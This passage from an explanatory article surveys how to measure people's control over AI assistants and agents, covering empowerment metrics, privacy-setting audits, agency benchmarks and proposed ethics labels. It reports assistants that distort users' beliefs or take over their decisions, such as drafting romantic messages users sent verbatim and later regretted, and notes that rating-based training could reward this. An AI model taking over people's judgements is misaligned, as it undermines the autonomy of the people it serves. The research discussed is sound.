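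In one example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. One assistant gives her seven switches unrelated to the goals and leaves her unable to reach any of them. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 choices, so she can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she wants at the first, second or third step. With the option of doing nothing, that makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would give her the switches, because they allow more histories.

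A settings page can offer many options but little control. For example, a user might be able to choose her agent's voice, name and colour scheme but not stop it from sharing her calendar.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to start from a list of goals and ask how likely the person is to reach each one if she tries. For products already in use, they derive a measure that needs two figures from the logs: how often people get what they were after, and how often an outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. If these are *p* and *r*, the outcomes carry at least this many bits of information about what the person was trying to do:

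*p* log₂(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

With *p* at 80% and *r* at 20%, the result is 1.2 bits. If both are 80%, the result is zero, because people get what they want no more often than they would by chance. But the formula also gives 1.2 bits when *p* is 20% and *r* is 80%, which means people get what they want far less often than they would by chance. A tester should therefore report both percentages along with the bits. The tester also needs to know what each user wanted, which ordinary logs often don't record.

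Giving one person more influence can also take it from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated small grid worlds in which an assistant helped one person while a bystander shared the space. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the setup. A test in a shared home or a hospital should therefore measure the agent's effect on people who don't own it.

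### What audits and benchmarks have found

Kochar and colleagues went through the public documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies in October 2026. They found 788 settings and actions by which someone could limit what a product does. The gaps were still large:

- 14 of 29 products let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising.
- 7 of 29 let them opt out of having their data used for analytics or product improvement.
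- 6 of 30 let them refuse to have people at the company, or its contractors, read their conversations.

Only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default, so users often can't tell what happens if they do nothing. The names of settings can also mislead users. Claude keeps "incognito" chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps "temporary" ones for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps "incognito" threads for 24 hours.

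The audit, conducted from the United States, recorded what companies say they offer but did not test whether the controls work. In one of Kochar and colleagues' own demonstrations, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' sites and passed on the user's request not to log her visits. The publishers that honoured the request stopped logging, but the agent provider's own log barely changed. The researchers add that a user can inspect her own computer to see whether an agent has deleted her data, but has to take a cloud provider's word for it.

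Benchmarks test a system's behaviour instead of its settings. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviours that they think support human agency and sent 25 language models 500 simulated requests for each. Another model scored the answers. On average, the models scored 24.2% for asking clarifying questions when a request lacked crucial information, and 39.2% for leaving important life decisions to the user. Four of the newest models tested scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, and all 25 are now out of date, so the averages are a poor guide to today's assistants.

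Some items may also not measure control. In the tests on important decisions, the user asks the model to decide and gives reasons, such as stress. A model that makes the decision loses points, although a person who knowingly hands over a decision may be exercising her autonomy. The scoring model agreed moderately well with the average of 468 human raters. The raters agreed much less with one another, evidently because people have different ideas of what supporting agency means.

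*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader benchmark that ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten frontier models. The models showed the behaviour that experts wanted in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Both benchmarks test conversations with invented users, so neither shows whether an agent with access to a bank account stays within its limits.

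*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude.ai, using software that did not show the researchers the raw text. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were substantially higher on personal subjects such as relationships. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. The replies they received sometimes included instructions on how many hours to wait before responding to the other person.

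Most of these findings concern potential harm, because a chat rarely shows what the person did next. But some users came back and said they regretted messages they had sent, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. A company that judges its agent by user ratings could therefore reward it for taking over decisions that people later wish they had made themselves.

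### Ethics labels

Few buyers will read an audit, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues propose "AI nutrition labels", which would summarise a model's effects on people and link to the tests and transcripts behind each score. For a personal agent, a label with the results of the five tests would be more useful than one with an overall grade. It could show, for instance, that the agent stopped within two seconds in 99 of 100 trials, and that users caught a quarter of the planted errors.

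Regulators and insurers need more detail. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) adapts the assurance case, a document in which engineers argue that something like an aircraft is safe enough to use. An assurance case divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. In the paper's version, the main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably object. Human control and consent come under respect for human autonomy, one of the paper's four core principles. Because each smaller claim has its own evidence, a critic can challenge a specific one, such as a claim that users can stop a robotaxi when the only evidence comes from trials with the company's own staff.

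The e-book experiment suggests that labels may not change what people choose. They could still help if insurers and regulators acted on them, or if shops refused to stock agents that failed the stop test. A label should show the software version and the date of the tests, and it should expire when an update changes the agent's tools or how it handles a stop.
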